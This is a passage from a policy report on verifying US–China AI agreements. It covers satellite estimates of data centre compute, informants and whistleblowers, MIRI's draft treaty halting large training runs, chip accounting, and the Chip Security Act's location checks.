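The prover therefore controls much of this evidence. Beijing controls the Chinese grid, customs service and banks, and Washington can put heavy pressure on their American counterparts. Spies may obtain genuine records, but a state that expects spies can keep false ones. It can't alter images from someone else's satellite, although it can hide things indoors.

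### From rooftop fans to a number of chips

Epoch AI's study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much outsiders can work out about a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and the Horinger site is one of the country's largest AI data centres. The study estimates the site's capacity in several steps.

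1. They looked for the AI buildings. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but one zone has few cooling towers. AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye left that zone out. Four finished buildings with dense cooling remained.
2. They converted cooling into power. Epoch AI has studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and can estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. The capacity per unit, multiplied by the number of units and divided by a small allowance for other sources of heat, gives the *IT power*, the electricity available to the computers themselves. The four buildings came to 286 megawatts (MW).
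3. They checked which buildings were running. Moving fans leave coloured ghosts in a satellite image, and one picture showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Three buildings were in operation by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in a public database, also allows for empty racks, because a report put occupancy in the district at about 76%. This leaves 170 MW in use.
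4. They inferred the chips. No satellite can see through the roof, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with what it was selling about four months before the building opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
5. They converted these into a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*, which is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. A 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, and the total is about 81,000.

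Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has the most computing capacity of any site in the world, about 14 times as much as Horinger.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for Horinger is wide, running from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the figure for Colossus 2 is exact, that is 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. The estimate is precise enough to show that Huawei's flagship is far behind the American one, but not to enforce a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, because that limit lies inside the interval.

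Some of the uncertainty comes from estimating cooling capacity. A cooling unit's real capacity can in theory be twice or half the estimate, although Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling for a Google site in Nebraska, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But the estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, an implausible amount for one building, because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooler for another.

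The assumption about the chips matters even more. If the same 170 MW fed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s and needing about 2 kilowatts, the three buildings would hold about 85,000 chips, equivalent to more than 210,000 H100s. That is two and a half times the estimate and well above its upper limit, yet the roof would look the same. Epoch AI has good reasons to think that Huawei fills its own data centre with its own chips, but a cheating state would try to make such reasoning fail.

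Horinger was also never a secret. Officials held a ceremony when work began in October 2023, Huawei published details of its servers, and a local government announced the completion of the fourth building. The study shows how well outsiders can measure a site they already know about, but finding a secret one is harder.

### How much power 100,000 chips need

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power and just over a million H100-equivalents. If all its chips are Blackwells, it has about 408,000 of them, and each accounts for about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. The ratio is similar at xAI, which, according to The Decoder, had installed 200 MW of cooling for about 110,000 Blackwell chips, or 1.8 kilowatts each.

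A site with 100,000 such chips therefore needs about 200 MW for its computers. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply this by 1.2 to 1.4 at peak, so the site as a whole draws

100,000 × 2 kW × (1.2 to 1.4) = 240 to 280 MW.

A 250 MW data center uses about a third as much electricity as San Diego, which draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Nearly all of the data center's electricity turns into heat. To carry that heat away in water that warms by 10°C, pumps would have to move about six tonnes of water every second. The site needs a substation or a power plant, long rows of coolers and a construction crew for most of two years.

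A site with 1,000 chips draws only 2.4 to 2.8 MW, which a large hospital can also use. That is about as much as 2,500 American homes, using the conversion in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Such a site fits into an existing factory or office block, and its cooling looks like that of other buildings. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at about 500 worldwide, few enough for an intelligence agency to examine one by one, but there are far too many possible smaller sites to do the same.

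Small sites would matter less if they could do little harm. The table below assumes that chips run at 40% of their peak speed. In 2024 the most powerful models took about 10^25 operations to train.

| Blackwell chips | Power with cooling | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4–2.8 MW | 2 months | 16 years |
| 16,000 | 38–45 MW | 4 days | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 240–280 MW | 14 hours | 2 months |

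A hidden site of 1,000 chips could repeat the largest training run of 2024 in about two months. If an agreement bans only runs a hundred times larger, a cheat could complete one in a year with 16,000 chips, at a site that draws less than 50 MW. The Federation of American Scientists considers imagery best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and even those can look too generic to spot unless the analyst already knows where to look. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar weakness below 100 MW. In early December 2026, its database covered only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, even though nearly all of the missing owners were presumably not hiding. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and intercepted messages would do better, but outsiders don't know by how much.

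*How to Catch a GPU* considers it difficult but not impossible to hide a larger site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is only 40,000 Blackwell chips drawing about 100 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put this much capacity under the sea in demanding conditions. Satellites would have a good chance of detecting the construction, especially if combined with checks on suppliers. A finished site would be much harder to find, since its heat would show only in very shallow or calm water, although maintenance ships might reveal it. Builders of a site in a mine can pass off the digging as ordinary mining, but the finished site may be easier to detect.

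A party to the agreement can also cheat by spreading the work over many small clusters, because developers are getting better at training one model across several places. A hundred sites of 1,000 chips each would have no visible power station or field of coolers, but every site would need its own electricians, guards and technicians, any of whom could report it.

### The same heat for any kind of work

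Once a verifier has found a site, it can use heat and power measurements to tell how large the site is and whether it is running, but not what it is computing. At 40% of peak speed, the chips at Horinger could be used to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 18 days or to answer customers' questions for the same period, and the fans would run in both cases.

Detailed power readings can sometimes distinguish training a model from using one, because the two load the chips differently. Someone has to take those readings at or near the data centre, and they are too coarse to show which model is running or for what purpose. An outside estimate is therefore an upper limit on what the site could have done. A verifier could use it to prove that Horinger was too small to have trained a certain model in a month, but not that Horinger did train it.

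### Who would know about a secret project

People inside a project know what its computers are for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes three ways to learn from them. They make up half of its six layers of checks. Whistleblower programmes encourage employees to report violations. Interviews may expose a violation that employees didn't mean to reveal, if their accounts conflict. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept messages without anyone's consent.

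The number of people who know depends on the kind of cheating. A hidden data centre involves builders, guards, maintenance crews, suppliers of chips and electricity, and contract and payment staff, as well as the researchers who use it and the officials who ordered it. If the state runs a forbidden project in a known data centre, the builders and suppliers have nothing to report. Only the researchers, the cluster's managers and some officials know about the project, and many of the researchers may believe the work is legal.

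OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in a secret project has a 0.5% chance of telling the other side. With 287 people, the chance that at least one of them talks is 1 − 0.995^287, or 76%. With 30 people it is 14%. This calculation assumes that people act independently, which is unrealistic because a state can vet, watch and frighten all of them at once. Still, it shows why a violator would want a small team, and why Baker and colleagues worry that AI systems will take over much of the engineering. They suggest training those systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A violator could remove that training, but the person who removed it could also talk.

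The people involved may be almost the only evidence of banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that would restrict some kinds of research as well as large training runs. Chips and data centres are the only inputs to such research with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips. The paper expects agencies to search for it as they once searched for secret weapons programmes, by identifying the people most likely to take part and watching whom they work for.

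### How a report could reach the other side

A worried engineer in a closed project cannot rely on encrypted email, because encryption protects a message in transit but not from a camera above the desk or a compromised laptop. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings instead. The agreement would oblige each state to send relevant employees to a building that the verifier secures, perhaps an office near the laboratory. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could identify an informant by how long they talked.

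An engineer who suspects nothing can still supply evidence by checking, in an interview, the part of the state's declaration that covers his or her own work. The engineer might remember 20,000 chips, for example, where the declaration lists 2,000. Baker and colleagues would keep the declaration on a computer that the prover supervises, with the screen turned away from both sides' officials so that the verifier does not see the secrets and the prover does not see which line made the engineer hesitate. The two sides would agree on the questions beforehand, so that the verifier could not use the interview to learn how to build a better model.

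The prover might send actors, or leave out the people who know most. The verifier can compare names with published research, test whether a supposed chip engineer knows about chips, and check whether a team looks too small for its job. It cannot meet everyone, because the largest companies in the supply chain have about 100,000 employees each.

These meetings take place away from the prover's sites, but they need the prover's consent. If a state refuses, the verifier is left with spies, defectors and tips to an anonymous reporting line. Refusal is a warning sign, and a treaty could treat it as a violation.

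Rewards could make people more willing to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information brings in. After three informants exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, the bank paid $415 million to settle and the informants received $83 million. Money would not protect an informant from prison, so Baker and colleagues also suggest offering asylum. An offer to an engineer in an authoritarian state would have to include the engineer's family, because the government could punish relatives who stayed behind.

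Existing AI whistleblower laws do not go this far. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act violations from August 2026. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill, would go further by letting workers who suffered retaliation win their jobs back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill was introduced in May 2025 and was still in committee in June 2026.

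All three protect people who tell their own authorities about a company. In the case that matters most for a treaty, the government is cheating or helping the company cheat. An American engineer who took evidence of a secret federal project to Beijing would risk prosecution for espionage, and a Chinese engineer who passed state secrets to Washington could face life in prison or the death penalty. An agreement would therefore need its own international office for reports, and each state would have to change its secrecy laws to permit narrowly defined disclosures to that office. Neither the United States nor China has offered to do so.

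### Punished informants and planted ones

Insiders can expose a secret nuclear programme, but they may be severely punished for it. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs and technical details of the country's secret weapons programme. His evidence was convincing because outside nuclear scientists could check it. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison, which probably discouraged his colleagues from following his example.

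Exiles run less risk, but they often have political aims of their own. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, a group that wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Analysts found the Natanz site in commercial satellite images and published them that December. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and saw centrifuges for enriching uranium. The source of the exiles' information is still disputed, and some accounts credit a foreign intelligence service. The group's later allegations have been much less reliable.

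Governments have also believed false informants. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his story in its case for the invasion of 2003, and he later admitted that he had made it up. A rival could plant a false informant. If a planted engineer led a government to make an accusation that was then publicly disproved, governments would be less willing to listen to the next honest engineer.

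A report is worth most when it tells the verifier where to look. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has a secret data centre. If there is one, an insider will report it 40% of the time. If there is none, a liar, a fantasist or a plant will produce a similar report 10% of the time. After the report, the chance of a real site rises only to

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 17%.

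That is much too low to justify an accusation. But the report names a valley, so satellites can now study one valley instead of a continent. If they would find suspicious cooling or power lines in 80% of cases where such a report is true and 10% of cases where it is false, finding them raises the chance that this report is true to about 63%, which is enough to demand an explanation. The Natanz case went roughly this way. Baker and colleagues would likewise pay rewards only for allegations that someone can confirm independently.

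### Warning instead of limits

States that won't accept limits might still want notice of what the other is doing. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance but could still build what they liked. Daley proposes no payment for disclosure. Each side's reward would be the other's disclosure, which would spare it a surprise and a hurried, expensive response.

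The bargain makes sense only if both states expect AI development to continue and neither believes that a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly. States must also lose more by reacting to a surprise than they gain by springing one. If a lead could be decisive, the state in front would give away its advantage by announcing its plans. This is the same change in payoffs that turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

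Outside observation already gives warning of new computing capacity. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first AI building was running by June 2025, so anyone watching had 20 months' notice. Observers get no such notice of a training run in a finished building. Daley's agreement therefore also needs records of how the chips are used, which satellites and informants cannot supply reliably. Verifiers also need to discover a run before the model has been trained and copied, because after that the discovery is too late to serve as a warning.

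Daley's main concern is that better monitoring can make agreement harder. The analysis that exposes a forbidden run can also reveal how often a laboratory experiments, how reliable its chips are and how fast the country could mobilise them. The watched state fears this and restricts access. Its rival then becomes less certain and asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the treaty cite any remaining doubt to demand even stricter checks. The argument applies fully to interviews but less to satellites, since a state cannot refuse to be photographed from orbit.

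### Rules that outside evidence can support

In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the treaty signed that year and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect largely by itself.

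An AI agreement at level 1 could do the same by regulating very large data centres. It could ban new sites above 200 MW or require that they be announced before construction. Such sites take a year or two to build and are hard to hide from above, so satellites would do most of the monitoring. The risk that insiders would report a hidden site would discourage a state from building underground. Either rule would limit how fast any one site could train a giant model.

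The limit should be in megawatts, because a site's cooling indicates how much power it uses. Each new generation of chips does more work with the same power, so the parties would have to lower the limit from time to time. They would also need a margin for error. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, an estimate of 250 MW at a site with a 200 MW limit is a reason to ask questions, while one above 400 MW is close to proof of a violation.

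A limit on a country's total computing power is much harder to police, because the total includes all the small sites that nobody has found. A limit on training runs works only if the threshold is too high to reach at a site below about 100 MW, even with a long run. For a run of a year, that threshold is well above 10^27 operations, according to the table above. Satellites cannot help enforce rules about what a model may be used for. An insider may occasionally expose a breach of such a rule, but no state can plan on that. A government that wants regular evidence about work in a known building has to send someone inside.

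## A treaty that halts large training runs, checked by inspectors

Inspectors need a right to enter a building and a rule they can check once inside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to write both. MIRI believes that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely kill everyone. The agreement's fifteen draft articles would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. The arrangement mostly belongs at trust level 1, because each side relies on its own inspectors and instruments.

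### What the draft would ban

The central rule limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. A run above 10^24 operations is illegal. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who confirm that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of an existing model.

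This ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they expect better algorithms to get more out of each operation.

States would also have to gather their chips where inspectors can see them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could move their chips into a large data centre and use them remotely. Each state would update a register of its chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

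These limits would not last if researchers kept finding ways to train more capable AI with fewer resources. The draft therefore bans research on better general training methods, on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips, but allows work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Governments would check compliance mainly by watching and interviewing researchers, and by placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors reviewing a mid-sized run may also find a training method that is not on the approved list, which would suggest that somebody has done banned research.

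The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Other states could join the council later. A technical body would keep the registers and pass everything it learns to both governments, so each can reach its own conclusions. Punishment would start with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware. A state that wants to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

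A party may request a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site, and once the Council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. But because the Council decides by consensus, the two founders, China and the United States, could each veto any inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Two rivals would probably need a similar rule, because otherwise each could block the inspections the other most wanted.

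### Counting, sealing and filming

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes checks that require no trusted chip. Each state declares its AI data centres and what they contain. Inspectors count the chips and check the identifiers of a random sample against the register. They also look for signs of tampering, attach seals that show whether anyone has opened a server, install cameras and monitor what enters and leaves the site. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper says such inspections could begin almost immediately with existing technology.

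A serial number is weak evidence by itself, since a cheater can print it on a dummy chip and move the real one elsewhere. Inspectors could disconnect a few randomly chosen servers from the network and time their chips on a hard calculation. The inspectors can check the answers on their own computers, so they do not have to trust anything a chip reports about itself.

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are dummies. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one dummy. If only 100 are dummies, the chance falls to 26%.

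Cameras save inspectors from repeating the count every week. Scher and Thiergart would point them at the chips to show that nobody adds, removes or swaps any. The host would still have a foreign device in a sensitive building, which is a small version of the H20 problem. But a camera is easier to accept, because it needs no connection to the servers and the host could insist that the recordings stay on site.

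Other officials would compare the register with sales records from chipmakers, distributors and the firms that assemble servers. A buyer who appears in those records but not in the register would have to explain why. Scher and colleagues think even secret government projects will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

### Why an idle chip is easier to check

Counting chips does not show what they are computing. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) identifies telling benign from dangerous AI use as a particular challenge. Evidence about what a running cluster is computing has to come from somebody's device inside the data centre.

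Inspectors need no such evidence for a cluster without electricity, because it cannot train anything, regardless of who made its chips or what backdoors they contain. Inspectors can disconnect the main supply and the backup generators, seal the switches and read a meter they brought themselves. Satellites can confirm that the fans have stopped. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this in less than a year. They advise against keeping ordinary servers in the same building, because cutting the power would stop those too.

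The draft requires the owner of a site to switch off its chips if the technical body cannot verify how they are used. Inspectors then keep checking that the chips stay off. Rivals who reject each other's monitoring devices would therefore lose the use of their chips, but they would not have to trust each other's claims.

A treaty that halts large training runs could be very expensive. Most AI chips would need to stay on to run existing models, and someone would have to show that they were doing nothing else. One proposal is to slow the connections between groups of chips, which hampers training much more than it hampers answering questions. If no such method satisfied both governments, the ban on large training runs would become a ban on most AI.

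The draft also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. AI systems have since done a growing share of AI research, so a halt that began now would probably have to restrict what existing models may work on. Inspectors cannot check this by counting chips or cutting the power.

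### How long sixteen chips would take

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. If a training run reaches 40% of that peak speed, 16 H100s need

10^24 / (16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the ceiling. Scher and colleagues give two years, because they assume 50% of peak speed and 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so two years is the safer figure for planning.

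Either way, training a forbidden model from scratch on an undeclared cluster of the permitted size would be impractical. The size limit protects less well against further training of an existing model, because anyone can download a capable model, and 16 H100s at the faster speed pass the 10^23 limit in 73 days.

Larger hidden clusters train models much faster. The table uses the draft's faster assumptions. The third column shows how long a cluster would need to train an equally capable model three years later, if algorithms kept improving at their historical rate. At that rate, the number of operations needed to reach the same ability falls to a third of the previous year's number each year.

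| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to an equal model three years later | When authorities should have found such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 6 minutes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1 hour | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 hours | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 4 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 27 days | Year 2 |

The deadlines in the last column come from an appendix to the draft. They roughly follow the time each cluster would need to break the limit, so authorities look first for the clusters that could break it soonest. They also show that the 120 days in the treaty text is optimistic for the smallest clusters.

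### Better algorithms and linked clusters

After three years of such progress, a cluster too small to need declaring could train in a month what would take it two years today. The largest legal run would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train today. The technical body could lower the thresholds, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues included the research ban to prevent this.

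Sudden jumps in training efficiency are another concern because they may come with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A few researchers with common hardware might find a similar improvement, and intelligence agencies are more likely to miss a small group than a large project.

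A cheat can also link many small clusters. One hundred groups of 16 H100s, each lawful and undeclared, would have cost about $50 million in 2025. Together they would pass 10^24 operations in about a week if linking them caused no loss of speed, or in a month if slow connections cut their efficiency to a quarter.

The draft forbids this by counting chips that work on one task as a single cluster, wherever they are. But an inspector who found one of the hundred groups would see nothing illegal without also discovering the traffic between them. The draft also caps the memory of an undeclared cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, which makes it harder to divide a large model among many groups. Its ban on research into scattered training comes late, because developers have already published much of that work.

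### Counting twenty million chips

Inspectors can count only the chips they can find. To estimate how many remain hidden, they would keep accounts:

missing chips = opening stock + chips made since − chips destroyed − chips counted at declared sites.

New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow each batch from the factory to a declared site and check their count against the memory makers' deliveries. China's growing chip industry would also have to open its factories to inspectors.

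A state could cheat by writing off 10,000 chips as faulty and secretly repairing them. To prevent this, the draft counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Inspectors would also have to watch the chips a factory rejects, because a plant that makes a million chips a year could hide 10,000 of them by falsely reporting 1% as defective.

The hard part is counting the chips that already exist when the treaty starts. Millions of AI chips existed when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, and they knew of no central record. *How to Catch a GPU*, discussed earlier, puts the number produced at 20.2 million, so a 3% error would be about 600,000 chips. The number smuggled into China is also highly uncertain. Scher and colleagues put it between 100,000 and a million H100s.

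Counting every chip as an H100, a cheat can pass the draft's ceiling in 12 days with 1,000 chips, or one in 20,000 of the world's stock. An inventory of a whole industry is unlikely to be accurate to one chip in 20,000. The low ceiling helps, because a single run slightly above it would probably not be a disaster.

Suppose instead that real danger begins at 10^27 operations. A cheat with 600,000 H100s could complete such a run in about 20 days, but the chips would draw roughly 600 megawatts. Satellites would probably reveal a site that large, though perhaps not a dozen sites of 50 megawatts each. One of these smaller sites, with 50,000 chips, would need about eight months to complete the run. Catching a site that satellites miss would require the chip accounts to be accurate to within about 50,000 chips, or a quarter of 1% of the stock, so an error of a few percent would be more than ten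 times too large.

Hidden chips would remain a problem even as they wore out. If a tenth of a hidden stock of 600,000 chips failed each year, about 350,000 would still work after five years. By then, better algorithms would let each one do 243 times as much, if they kept improving at the historical rate. Scher and colleagues therefore reject tracking only new chips. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if those become a small share of the total.

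### What nuclear inspections can teach

Before leading the RAND paper on insiders, Baker compared AI treaties with nuclear arms control in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) and found plausible similarities. Both kinds of agreement restrict companies as well as governments, involve closely guarded secrets, face violators with ample resources, and require a national inventory of items that have peaceful uses.

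The nuclear record shows that rivals can accept a lot of inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 850 on-site inspections under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of their missiles (Glaser, 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*). At the gate of a missile plant in Votkinsk, American inspectors used an x-ray machine to confirm that the Soviet Union was making only a permitted type, without entering the plant.

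The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre. IAEA inspectors rely on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and an AI inspectorate would use much the same equipment.

Chips are in one way easier to account for than nuclear material, because inspectors can count them one by one. Plutonium moves through a plant in liquids and powders that instruments measure imperfectly. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error leaves 80 kilograms unaccounted for, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The agency makes up for such errors with cameras, seals and visits.

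But a missing AI chip is harder to find than missing plutonium, because it gives off no radiation and looks much like any other computer part. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level also falls by two thirds every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. And a cheat who has trained a forbidden model can copy it without limit, which a thief can't do with a stolen bomb.

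Most IAEA inspections take place in countries that have given up nuclear weapons, whereas the draft would send inspectors into the most valuable data centres of the two leading powers. In 2023, Baker thought states were less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a fairly low priority, but expected the gap to narrow if the dangers became more pressing. The Alva Myrdal Centre expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems.

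### Objections to a halt

The most obvious objection is that a halt would hurt ordinary users and industry. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models, factories could keep making AI chips, and the technical body could exempt areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. They concede that the world would lose the benefits of better models and that financial markets would suffer. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. Someone who puts the chance at 0.01% could reasonably oppose the treaty.

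Inspection would also be intrusive, because inspectors would read developers' code and training data, and governments would track researchers. The draft requires access to be supervised and logged, and it bars inspectors from removing storage devices. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see code live on site with restricted contact with home, perhaps until the secrets they know are out of date.

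Some critics fear that governments would use these powers to oppress people. Scher and colleagues accept that the risk is real but think the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is near.

A halt requires the leading state to give up the most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, but they estimate that it would lose that lead in about six months if it paused alone. The leader would still keep its chips and could resume training if the treaty collapsed, which gives a state with fewer chips good reason to worry. A state with a declared site of 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 operations about three hours after expelling the inspectors, and 10^27 in under four months.

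The draft lets the Council limit chip production, which would stop either side from building up a larger reserve. It mentions but does not adopt stronger measures, such as moving important data centres to third countries or fitting each side's clusters with a switch that lets the other disable them. Such switches would revive the H20 dispute, since each government would have to install the remote shutdown that Chinese regulators feared in Nvidia's chips.

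Military sites may be the hardest case. Armies and intelligence agencies have computers well above the 16-chip limit and will not want foreigners near them. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might see this as unfair. A cheating government would also choose such a site for a banned project. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities.

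For chips already on a base, the parties could cap the base's electricity supply and let inspectors meter the line outside the fence. A base that draws 5 megawatts and has no generator of its own cannot run more than about 5,000 H100s. But 5,000 H100s could pass 10^24 operations in little more than two days, so the cap would have to be far lower to enforce the draft's limit.

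## Chip sales with location checks run by the seller

A country that makes the best AI chips can sell them on the condition that it may check where they are. In this asymmetric bargain, the buyer gets chips it cannot make itself, and the seller does not have to open its own data centres. This is trust level 2, because the seller relies on a device that the buyer has to tolerate.

The United States has already made deals of this kind. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Counting each chip as 2.5 H100s, each company could buy the equivalent of about 87,500 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's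 flagship site at Horinger. Neither country makes advanced AI chips, so both had good reason to accept the conditions.

China has its own chip industry and fears American sabotage. When the US government allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 there, it required a third party to review the chips before export, Newsday reports. That review can't show where a chip goes afterwards.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

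The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop chip smuggling. Smugglers often buy through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia. The company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes shipments ranging from a handful of chips to 10,000.

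The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department one year, up from 180 days in the original bill, to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to any foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had diverted a chip to a forbidden destination, but only "to the maximum extent practicable", according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

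The department could choose among about four mechanisms, and the choice would determine how much anyone has to trust the chips. An audit belongs at level 1 because officials can visit and count the chips without relying on a foreign device. Another option, a signed statement from the company that owns the chips, gives little more assurance than a declaration at level 0. Only location signals from the chips themselves would put the arrangement at level 2.

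Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can put borrowed chips in the racks for the day.

The Act does not require a kill switch, and the usual method of locating a chip does not need one, according to Transformer. Nvidia opposes kill switches because they would give hackers a way into the chip (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Leaving them out meets only part of the Chinese regulator's complaint about the H20, because the regulator also objected to tracking. Without a kill switch, the seller cannot disable a diverted chip and can only refuse to supply more.

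The committee approved the Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the conservative think tank American Compass. By July, Senate negotiators planned to add it to the annual defence bill with two other measures against China's chip supply, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's government objected. Semafor reported in August that the White House also opposed the three bills.

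On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the bills the last approval they needed. Politico called this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the Act, and that the final text was due within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law in some form.

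One of the accompanying bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, however much monitoring China accepted. The location checks would apply to buyers in other countries, to stop them from passing chips on to China. The Chip Security Act is a working example of how a seller can monitor a buyer, but it does not offer China a bargain.

### How signal delay limits where a chip can be

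Satellite navigation is a poor way to track a chip because the signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative uses *landmarks*, trusted servers at known locations.

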